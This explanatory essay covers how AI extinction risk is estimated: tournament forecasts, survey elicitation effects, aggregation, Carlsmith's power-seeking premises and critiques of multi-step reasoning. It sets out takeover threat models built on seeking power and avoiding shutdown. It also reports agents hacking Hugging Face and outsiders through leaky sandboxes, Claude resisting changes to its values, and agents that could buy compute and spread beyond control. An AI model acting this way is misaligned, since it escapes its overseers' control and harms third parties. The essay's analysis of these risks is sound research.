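By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

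| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

We can estimate how much this should shift our trust towards the experts by treating the two groups' forecasts as rival theories. Each of the four results was between two and four times as likely on the experts' theory. Because the same rapid improvement in AI models lies behind all four, they are close to being a single observation, and together they favour the experts by a factor of perhaps three or four. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65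 to 1. The evidence also concerns the speed of AI progress, which is only one ingredient of an extinction forecast.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual figure was $7.50. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 60 times the actual amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but this proved right only for AI. The pattern seems to reflect a habit of expecting a lot from one's own subject more than superior insight.

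The groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, but the typical participant did not beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The group medians were considerably more accurate than the typical participant but still did not beat the trend rule.

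Accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-range risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were about as worried as the rest. Superforecasters did worse than the experts on the AI questions, which weakens the usual reason for preferring their 0.38% estimate, their forecasting record. But the experts' better record on these questions doesn't make their extinction estimates more authoritative, because someone can correctly predict how fast models will learn mathematics and still be wrong about whether they will kill everyone.

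Later forecasts have mostly erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July. Todd also quotes the 2024 wave of AI Impacts' survey, so some of its results are now public. The median respondent in December 2024 thought AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

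A group of mostly worried forecasters did better at predicting the technology itself. The research group Epoch AI analysed predictions about 2025 from 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Their median forecasts for most tests of AI ability were close. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, they predicted a score of 40%, and the best model got 40.7%. But they predicted only about half the actual revenue of three leading AI companies. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, so short-range accuracy again gave little help in choosing between long-range views.

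### Percentages and "1 in X"

The tournament also exposed a problem with asking people for small probabilities. The institute put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates. Answering in percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

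This time the median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These were lower than before by factors of 750,000 and 600,000, respectively.

Two explanations seem plausible. When asked for a percentage, people may think of whole numbers between 0 and 100, so they express "very unlikely" as 1, 2 or 5. The examples of very rare events may also have pulled answers down towards their own probabilities, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The new median was close to the chance of a newborn becoming president. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Separating them would require showing one group rare examples written as percentages and another group common examples written as odds.

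The lower figure, 1 in 15 million, is not obviously the better estimate. Mammal species typically last around a million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of very roughly 1 in 10,000 per century. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so our natural risk may well be lower, but the 1 in 15 million also has to cover nuclear war and engineered diseases. It seems more likely that most respondents had no number in mind and took one from the question.

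If the same thing happens to experts, the 5% median in the survey of AI researchers could be an artefact of asking for percentages. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt this, besides the point that someone with a one-in-a-million estimate would type 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many researchers answered 10%, 50% or more, and it is hard to believe that all of them meant a tiny number, or that only those who answered 5% did. AI Impacts also knows of only one such experiment, and even if the effect is widespread, the answers in odds might not be more reliable. And if seeing a few rare events for comparison corrected high estimates, researchers who had thought about the subject at length should give lower figures than the rest, and they don't.

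The shape of the answers is the strongest argument, and it defends the survey against the claim that an answer of 5% really means one in a million. It is less effective against the milder claim that a true 0.5% gets rounded up to 5% because 5% looks more respectable. The argument from long reflection is weaker, since people may have reflected at length because they were already worried.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the switch to odds to have a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. A critic replied that a much smaller effect could still be huge. If the switch lowered experts' answers by even a factor of a hundred, their 3% would become 0.03%.

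The tournament's briefing on AI may also have anchored forecasts. It listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys, four of which gave exactly 5%, and the experts' median was not far below that. The superforecasters read the same briefing and settled at 0.38%, so the list did not keep everyone close to 5%.

### Combining answers that differ by a factor of thousands

When answers are this far apart, how they are combined can matter as much as the answers themselves. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median is 1%, but the mean is about 12.2%, mostly because of the 50% forecast.

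A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds. It converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), so that 50% becomes 1 and 10% becomes 0.111. It then multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root, which gives odds of 0.0102, equivalent to a probability of 1.01%.

The three methods react differently when one person's answer changes:

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
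|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 1% | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| The same, but the highest is 99% | 1% | 22.0% | 2.5% |
| The same, but the lowest is 0.0001% | 1% | 12.2% | 0.4% |

The arithmetic mean depends heavily on the highest estimate and hardly at all on the lowest. The geometric mean is sensitive to both, but a single estimate of exactly zero makes it zero, whatever the other estimates are. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* therefore leaves out the zeros when it combines the participants' estimates.

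The right method depends on why we think the forecasters disagree. If one of the five is right and we have no idea which, our own probability should be the mean. The forecaster who says 50% then has a one-in-five chance of being right, which alone adds ten percentage points to our estimate. If all five are making noisy guesses from the same evidence, the geometric mean is more sensible, because it treats guesses ten times too high and ten times too low as errors of about the same size. The median is the view of a typical member of the group.

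The institute's headline figures are medians, so the worried minority has little effect on them. About one participant in twenty gave AI extinction a probability of 37% or more. Those people alone would add nearly two percentage points to the mean, several times the superforecasters' median. A newspaper could accurately report a much higher risk from the same data by using the mean.

### The expert panel

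Since the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, held in May and June 2026. The institute asked for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the tournament's scale, killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts gave estimates for two scenarios of AI progress up to 2030, a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

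| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | With no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

The median expert's estimate for 2100 is five times as high if progress is rapid. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a conditional forecast shows which things go together, and they may do so without one causing the other. For instance, fierce competition between companies could produce both faster progress and weaker precautions. The forecast therefore doesn't establish that rapid progress itself multiplies the danger by five. The forecasters did argue in their written reasons, however, that faster progress adds to the danger by leaving governments and societies less time to adapt.

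The slow scenario looks out of date in one respect. In the description the panel received in 2025, AI would rarely produce new and workable solutions to difficult problems, but by October 2026, according to Todd, it had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. The rapid scenario requires far more than mathematics, including physical skills, so the world may end up between the two scenarios.

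The panel's 5% for 2100 is less than half the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 for much the same event. A simple explanation is that the panel draws on a wider range of people, most of whom did not sign up to discuss existential risk. Experts are unlikely to have become less worried, because AI advanced faster than forecasters expected between the two estimates.

An earlier result from the panel needed correcting. In the first wave, participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and estimated what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each description fitted best. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute reported this predicted share of panelists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

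Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, compared the mistake to reading a predicted vote share as a chance of winning. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. On the panel, one forecaster could answer 23% because they are sure progress will be moderate but expect 23% of panelists to call it rapid anyway. Another could give the same answer because they see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and expect that otherwise nobody will.

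One of the report's authors at first defended the wording, arguing that the answers could still be read as probabilities. Asking people to predict a future vote gives the organisers something they can score, as reciprocal scoring does. By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The catastrophe figures from the ninth wave do not have this problem, because that question asked for a probability directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes another question that asked for a probability directly. Experts were asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that human-level AI exists, and the median answer was 80%.

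### Forecasts made by AI systems

In September 2026 the institute began asking AI systems the same kind of question. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) says that its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO, or "Automatic AI Risks Outlook" in some coverage) uses four of the most capable models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short justification. The process runs every week, and the published figure is the median of the four, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

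On 10 September the models' forecast for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last two figures are more than double the human experts'. Opus 5's estimate for 2050 was 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5%, so a different choice of four models could have changed the headline figure considerably.

The argument for listening to AI forecasters is that in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's own test of forecasting ability, which uses questions with answers that arrive soon. Alexander reports two weaknesses. When the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on "what if" questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts Alexander consulted thought they were still behind the top superforecasters. Like humans, AI forecasters have also tended to underestimate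 AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

The models have access to the surveys, the tournament results and the arguments of prominent researchers, so their forecasts are not independent evidence in the way that a new measurement would be. If the published estimates are consistently too high or too low, the models' forecasts may well be wrong in the same direction.

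AIRO's more useful forecasts may be those of smaller AI-related disasters of various sizes, such as harm equivalent to 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, observes that we can watch for these smaller losses and might learn something from them about the larger risks. The human panel's median expert made a similar prediction, giving a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and an even chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2035. In the 2030s, forecasters will be able to check whether these events are happening at about the predicted rate. A good score would show that a forecaster understands accidents and cyberattacks, which is some reason to listen to her about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, however, that kind of skill was not associated with any particular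 view of the long-range risk.

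## Calculating the probability from a chain of steps

The surveys and tournaments mostly asked people for the probability of a catastrophe as a whole. An alternative is to list the steps that would lead to one, estimate each step and multiply the estimates. The imaginary forecaster who arrived at a 9% chance of extinction by 2100 did this with three steps. Every estimate after the first must be conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. For three steps,

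P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B).

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that this rule holds whether or not the steps influence one another. But the product covers only catastrophes that pass through every step. To get the total risk, we have to add the probability of reaching the same end another way, such as through a gradual loss of human power without any single disaster. If we leave that probability out, we are assuming it is zero.

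### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 caused by misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers and users did not intend. His argument relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown. More money and computers help with most goals, and a system can't pursue any goal once it is switched off.

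Carlsmith focuses on what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what they would gain from having power over people.

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Probability | Product so far |
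|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
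| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute their own. He is not certain of the second premise because collections of specialised programs might do most useful work without a planning agent.

He found the third premise the hardest to judge. Developers train AI by selecting systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, which gives them no direct control over a system's objectives. So he expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually encounters, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems before release.

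If the third premise is true, Carlsmith thinks that somebody careless will probably use a dangerous system and that competitors will feel pressure to follow. He gives the fourth premise only 65%, mainly because he expects smaller failures to come first and give people a chance to respond. The fourth premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. The fifth requires much more, the end of human control, though he thinks a world that had let a trillion dollars of damage happen would be in serious trouble.

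Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, such as one caused by a system built out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the six premises. When he joined Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that AI had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future, this time with no deadline.

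He warned readers not to put much weight on the original 5%, since his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to 40%. Multiplying several probabilities makes such instability hard to avoid. Raising each of the first five premises by ten percentage points would have given 12%, and lowering each by ten points would have given 1.8%. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, while six at 50% each give 1.6%.

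### The same premises, other people's numbers

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to assign their own probabilities to the premises. In its questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it described these as "rough subjective probabilities" for imprecisely defined claims. Twelve reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their reviews, and their overall estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the results of a later exercise in which the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters.

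The table compares Carlsmith with the superforecasters and three of the reviewers: the philosopher David Thorstad, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 75% | 30% | 77% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 20% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
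| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 0.1% | 15% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 30% | 50% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 40% | 0.5% | 30% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 65% | 1% |

The method is most useful here because it shows what two people disagree about. Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, even though he thought APS systems were more likely to be feasible by 2070. The third premise accounts for a factor of 400 and the fifth for a factor of 80, while the other four together account for a factor of only about seven. The two would do better to discuss whether power-seeking is hard to prevent and whether people could lose power for good than to argue about the pace of AI progress, which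 would not bring them closer to agreement.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, whose probabilities multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. For the last three, the products are 0.5% and 25%. So they thought it more likely that the world would face strong incentives to build agents that are hard to make safe, but they were far more confident that people would contain the damage. They also gave only 40% to the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith replies that this is largely a question of ethics, on which a good forecasting record carries less weight. Even with his 95% for that premise, the product of all six of their probabilities would be only 0.5%.

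### The multiple-stage fallacy

The last two rows of the table differ for Kokotajlo and the superforecasters, whose overall estimates are higher than the products. Part of the superforecasters' difference may arise because multiplying a group's median answers doesn't necessarily give the median of its members' totals. This can't explain Kokotajlo's difference, because his numbers all come from one person. He was worried that breaking the argument into steps makes the total too low, a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

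Yudkowsky gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each one, and put his overall chance at 2%. By the following March Trump had cleared four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the remaining two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Silver had probably judged the later hurdles by what he believed in August. Having cleared four, Trump was evidently a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and so more likely to clear the last two.

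An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each of three safeguards has a 90% chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Overall, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying the three chances together gives 12.5%. But if the first safeguard fails, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance that the second fails rises to 82%. If the second fails too, the chance for the third is 89%. The correct chance that all three fail is 50% × 82% × 89%, or about 36%, nearly three times as high.

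Yudkowsky describes two further mistakes. People forget that other routes may lead to the same outcome without every listed step. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's and the most pessimistic of the reviewers, suspected that this explained much of Carlsmith's result. He points out in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that someone who gives each step a probability near 50% will get about 1.6% from six steps and 12.5% from three, and that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

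Carlsmith and Soares each made estimates with three premises and with six, which gives some evidence on whether the number of steps mattered. Carlsmith gave the three premises 65%, 35% and 20%, and got about 5%, as he had with six. This is a weak test, since he already knew his first answer and admits that he was used to thinking in six steps. Soares got 77% with three premises and 69% with six, so doubling the number of steps lowered his estimate by eight percentage points. The gap between him and Carlsmith is about 70 points, and most of it must come from their different beliefs about AI.

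Carlsmith accepts part of the criticism. He had been considering a higher figure for the fifth premise, because a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI is probably one in which such systems are hard to stop. But he thinks multiplying probabilities is right when a claim does need several things to be true, such as the claim that a shark will eat you during a lightning strike just after you win the lottery. In his view, AI catastrophe has at least two or three such parts: somebody has to build the technology, controlling it has to be difficult, and people have to fail.

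Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method more generally. Businesses routinely predict sales by estimating what share of potential customers will get through each stage before a purchase, and he says this works much better than guessing the final share directly. He concedes that estimating the later steps of an unlikely chain requires imagining that you have already been surprised several times, which is hard. The main weakness of the calculation for AI is that there are no past catastrophes to count, whereas a business can count how many visitors reach each stage. The probabilities for AI are therefore guesses, and multiplying them doesn't make them more accurate.

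### Persuasive stories and chains of survival

Breaking an argument into steps could also push estimates up. People sometimes judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* gives the example that it can't be more likely that today is Saturday and sunny than that it is Saturday. A well-told account of an AI takeover can lead readers into this mistake because each event seems to follow naturally from the last, so they may give every step a probability of 80% or 90%. Carlsmith was uneasy about this himself, because his scenario struck him as "a very specific way things could go" and he thinks detailed visions of the future are usually wrong.

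*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that adding more routes to catastrophe can exaggerate the risk in a similar way. Suppose somebody lists ten independent ways for AI to destroy humanity and gives each 5%, because a smaller number would sound overconfident. The chance that at least one happens is 40%. If the true figure for each is 0.5%, the total is only about 5%. Yudkowsky's advice to consider other routes therefore works only if people are willing to give some of them very low probabilities.

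The estimate can also depend on whether we list the conditions for catastrophe or for survival. Soares gives an example in which humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers address it seriously and competently. A cautious person might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares says these aren't his own figures, but they look as moderate as Carlsmith's and imply a 77.5% chance of disaster.

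*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) also starts from survival, but treats the conditions as alternatives, any one of which would be enough. Its argument for catastrophe has two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that it will then destroy humanity. The paper identifies four main ways one of these premises could be false, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 90% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 66%. If each has a 50% chance, the risk is 6%.

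The better structure depends on whether safety needs several things to go right or just one. If people have to solve the technical problem and also get every developer to adopt the solution, Soares' structure is better. If either a ban or a technical solution would be enough, catastrophe is the outcome that needs several failures. Anyone unsure which applies can estimate both chains and check that the probabilities of catastrophe and survival add up to 100%. A person who gets 5% for catastrophe from one chain and 22.5% for survival from the other has made a mistake in at least one of them.

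### A formula with two routes to doom

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use fewer steps than Carlsmith but allow for a second route. Their formula has four probabilities, each conditional on the events before it:

- p₁: within some chosen period, somebody builds transformative AI, which does every economically valuable task better than people.
- p₂: it takes over the most important decisions, and people can no longer interfere.
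- p₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p₄: its goals are good at first, but it fails to correct them when circumstances change or they turn out to be flawed.

The last two each lead to doom, by which Growiec and Prettner mean extinction or permanent disempowerment, so the formula adds the two routes together:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. A single chain of four 50% steps would give 6.25%. The threefold difference comes from how the formula combines the same moderate guesses.

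Growiec and Prettner then look for inputs that reproduce well-known estimates. These are some of their scenarios:

| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Chances Are Slim" | 90% | 95% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| "Aligned ASI Possible" | 70% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| "Radically Agnostic" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
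| "Grok Will Know Better" | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| "Nothing Ever Changes" | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% |
| "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI" | 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |

The 0.38% matches the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament, and the 0.01% is meant to represent LeCun's view. But Growiec and Prettner chose the inputs themselves and warn readers not to attribute them to the people whose totals they match. With four unknowns and one total, many sets of inputs would fit equally well, so the formula's ability to reproduce every estimate is not evidence that any estimate is right.

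The three scenarios all have totals between 15% and 20%, but a government would want to respond differently to each. In one, powerful AI is certain to arrive, but people will probably stay in charge. In another, AI will probably take over but will almost certainly be benevolent. In the third, nobody knows how likely any of the steps is.

Growiec and Prettner say that, to their knowledge, nobody has asked experts for these four probabilities. The closest substitute is the answers to Carlsmith's premises, but these don't match the formula exactly. Carlsmith has separate steps for the first serious damage and for its growth into permanent disempowerment, so people have a chance to recover in between. In the formula, a misaligned system that has taken over always leads to doom. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that the formula also leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, because it assigns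 no AI risk to a world without a takeover.

### What events have settled

By December 2026, Carlsmith's first two premises were close to settled. An APS system has to beat the best humans only at some tasks that bring power. AI has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, and the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without being told to. Strategic awareness is harder to demonstrate. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude resisted changes to its values, which suggests at least some understanding of what such changes would mean for its goals. As for incentives, OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn more than $100 billion a year.

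Setting both premises to 100% and leaving the other figures unchanged raises Carlsmith's product from 5% to about 10% and the superforecasters' from 0.2% to 0.3%. Thorstad's remains below one in half a million. The arrival of capable agents therefore does little to bring the three estimates closer, because they never differed much on the first premise.

The remaining figures may need to change too. Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40%, partly because 50 years is a long time to learn how to make AI safe. Capable agents arrived much sooner, so researchers had less time to prepare, which is a reason to raise the figure. But today's systems may meet his definition and still be far too weak to disempower anyone. In that case, people could learn from these systems' failures before building anything more dangerous.

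The fourth premise has not come true, since no AI system has done anything like a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) offers a more testable version of the argument for the premises that remain open. It separates the claim that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals from the claim that such systems will seek power. Researchers can look for both misaligned goals and power-seeking in existing models. The fifth premise, which concerns whether people could contain a much more capable system, is harder to test in advance, and the superforecasters differ most from Carlsmith on it.

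## Reasons for a very low estimate

Thorstad put the chance of catastrophe at 0.00002%, and LeCun rates it below that of an asteroid strike. Some people with such low estimates argue that humans will keep control of AI, while others argue only that humanity would survive losing it. The second argument can justify a lower estimate for extinction without changing the estimate for permanent disempowerment.

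A very low estimate requires great confidence in the argument behind it. Suppose a person thinks the risk is 10% if a reassuring argument is wrong and zero if it is right. If she is 90% sure of the argument, her estimate should be 1%. To reach 0.01%, the figure Growiec and Prettner use for LeCun's view, she has to be 99.9% sure. She could also reach it with three such arguments, each 90% likely to be right, but only if the failure of one would not make her doubt the others. Often it would. For example, if AI systems turned out to have dangerous goals, she would have reason to doubt that training can control them.

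### AI systems want nothing

One argument for a very low estimate is that a system will try to seize power only if it wants something, and AI systems have no wants of their own. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued along these lines in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where he treated intelligence and ambition as separate. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry similarly answers "nothing much". Animals compete for dominance because natural selection favoured ancestors who did, but Boudry and his co-author Simon Friederich think AI development is more like dog breeding, because developers decide which systems to keep and prefer obedient ones.

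Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, used to rely on the same argument. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, in which he mainly argued that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill everyone. The recording never appeared, and Gowers thinks this was probably because his objections were too elementary to interest Yudkowsky. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) sorts the debate into layers. The bottom layer contains people's first objections, the second contains the standard answers, and the third contains replies to those answers. He now puts his own earlier objections in the bottom layer.

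Gowers admits that he had avoided reading about the risk, partly because he feared it would give him moral responsibilities. He started after a fellow medallist, Jacob Tsimerman, gave up mathematical research for AI safety and asked him to join an advisory panel. He then learned disturbing details of the Hugging Face incident and read Yudkowsky and Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* within a day. He says he is still far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. His change of mind is weak evidence that the risk is high, but better evidence that an able person can hold a sceptical argument for years without looking up the reply.

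The standard reply is that the danger depends on how a system behaves, whether or not it has desires. A chess program feels nothing about winning, yet it picks moves that lead to a win and counters its opponent's moves. A system that dealt with money, computers and people in the same way could do great harm without wanting anything in the human sense.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace's collection of objections for AI Impacts, begins with the reasons to expect such goal-directed behaviour. Customers will pay for it, and training may produce it even when nobody intends it. A system with conflicting aims also undermines its own efforts, which may push it towards pursuing one aim consistently. Grace doubts that these pressures are strong enough to produce what the case for catastrophe requires, which is something closer to pursuing a single goal above everything else. A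 program can be goal-directed enough to handle a business task without being that extreme.

LeCun is unimpressed by the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, in which its agents did things nobody wanted them to do. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain the agents. Anthropic at first gave a similar explanation for incidents in which its model Claude hacked outsiders, writing to Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to a critic whose list Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company later walked the letter back. Its chief executive, Dario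 Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes, but his explanation does not support the argument that AI is unlikely to seize control because it has no desires of its own. If agents attacked another company merely because doing so helped with a task they had been set, then an AI can act against people's wishes without such desires. The incidents show that AI can break through restraints, but not that it has lasting ambitions, since overreaching during one task is very different from pursuing power for months and concealing it.

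Boudry and Friederich accept that their comparison with breeding has a limit. Dogs stay tame because people choose which ones breed, but if AI systems copied themselves without supervision, selection would favour the ones best at surviving and spreading. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks something like this could happen. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he describes agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control.

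People could use AI to cause a catastrophe even if AI never wants anything. Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, which would make terrible weapons easier to create. He thinks many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. A catastrophe that people cause with an obedient AI counts towards p(doom), though it is not a loss of control. The argument that AI won't want anything therefore can't bring p(doom) close to zero without a further argument about misuse.

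### Training already produces controllable systems

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine-learning researchers, allow that AI can have goals but think developers can shape them. Their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can read and alter every number inside a neural network, and training adjusts those numbers in whatever direction improves the system's behaviour. Parents and employers have no such access to a brain, yet they usually manage to bring up and direct other people.
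2. Human writing is full of moral judgments, so a model learns what people value early on, before it is capable of elaborate deception.
3. Developers can therefore give each generation of AI acceptable values and use it to help supervise the next.

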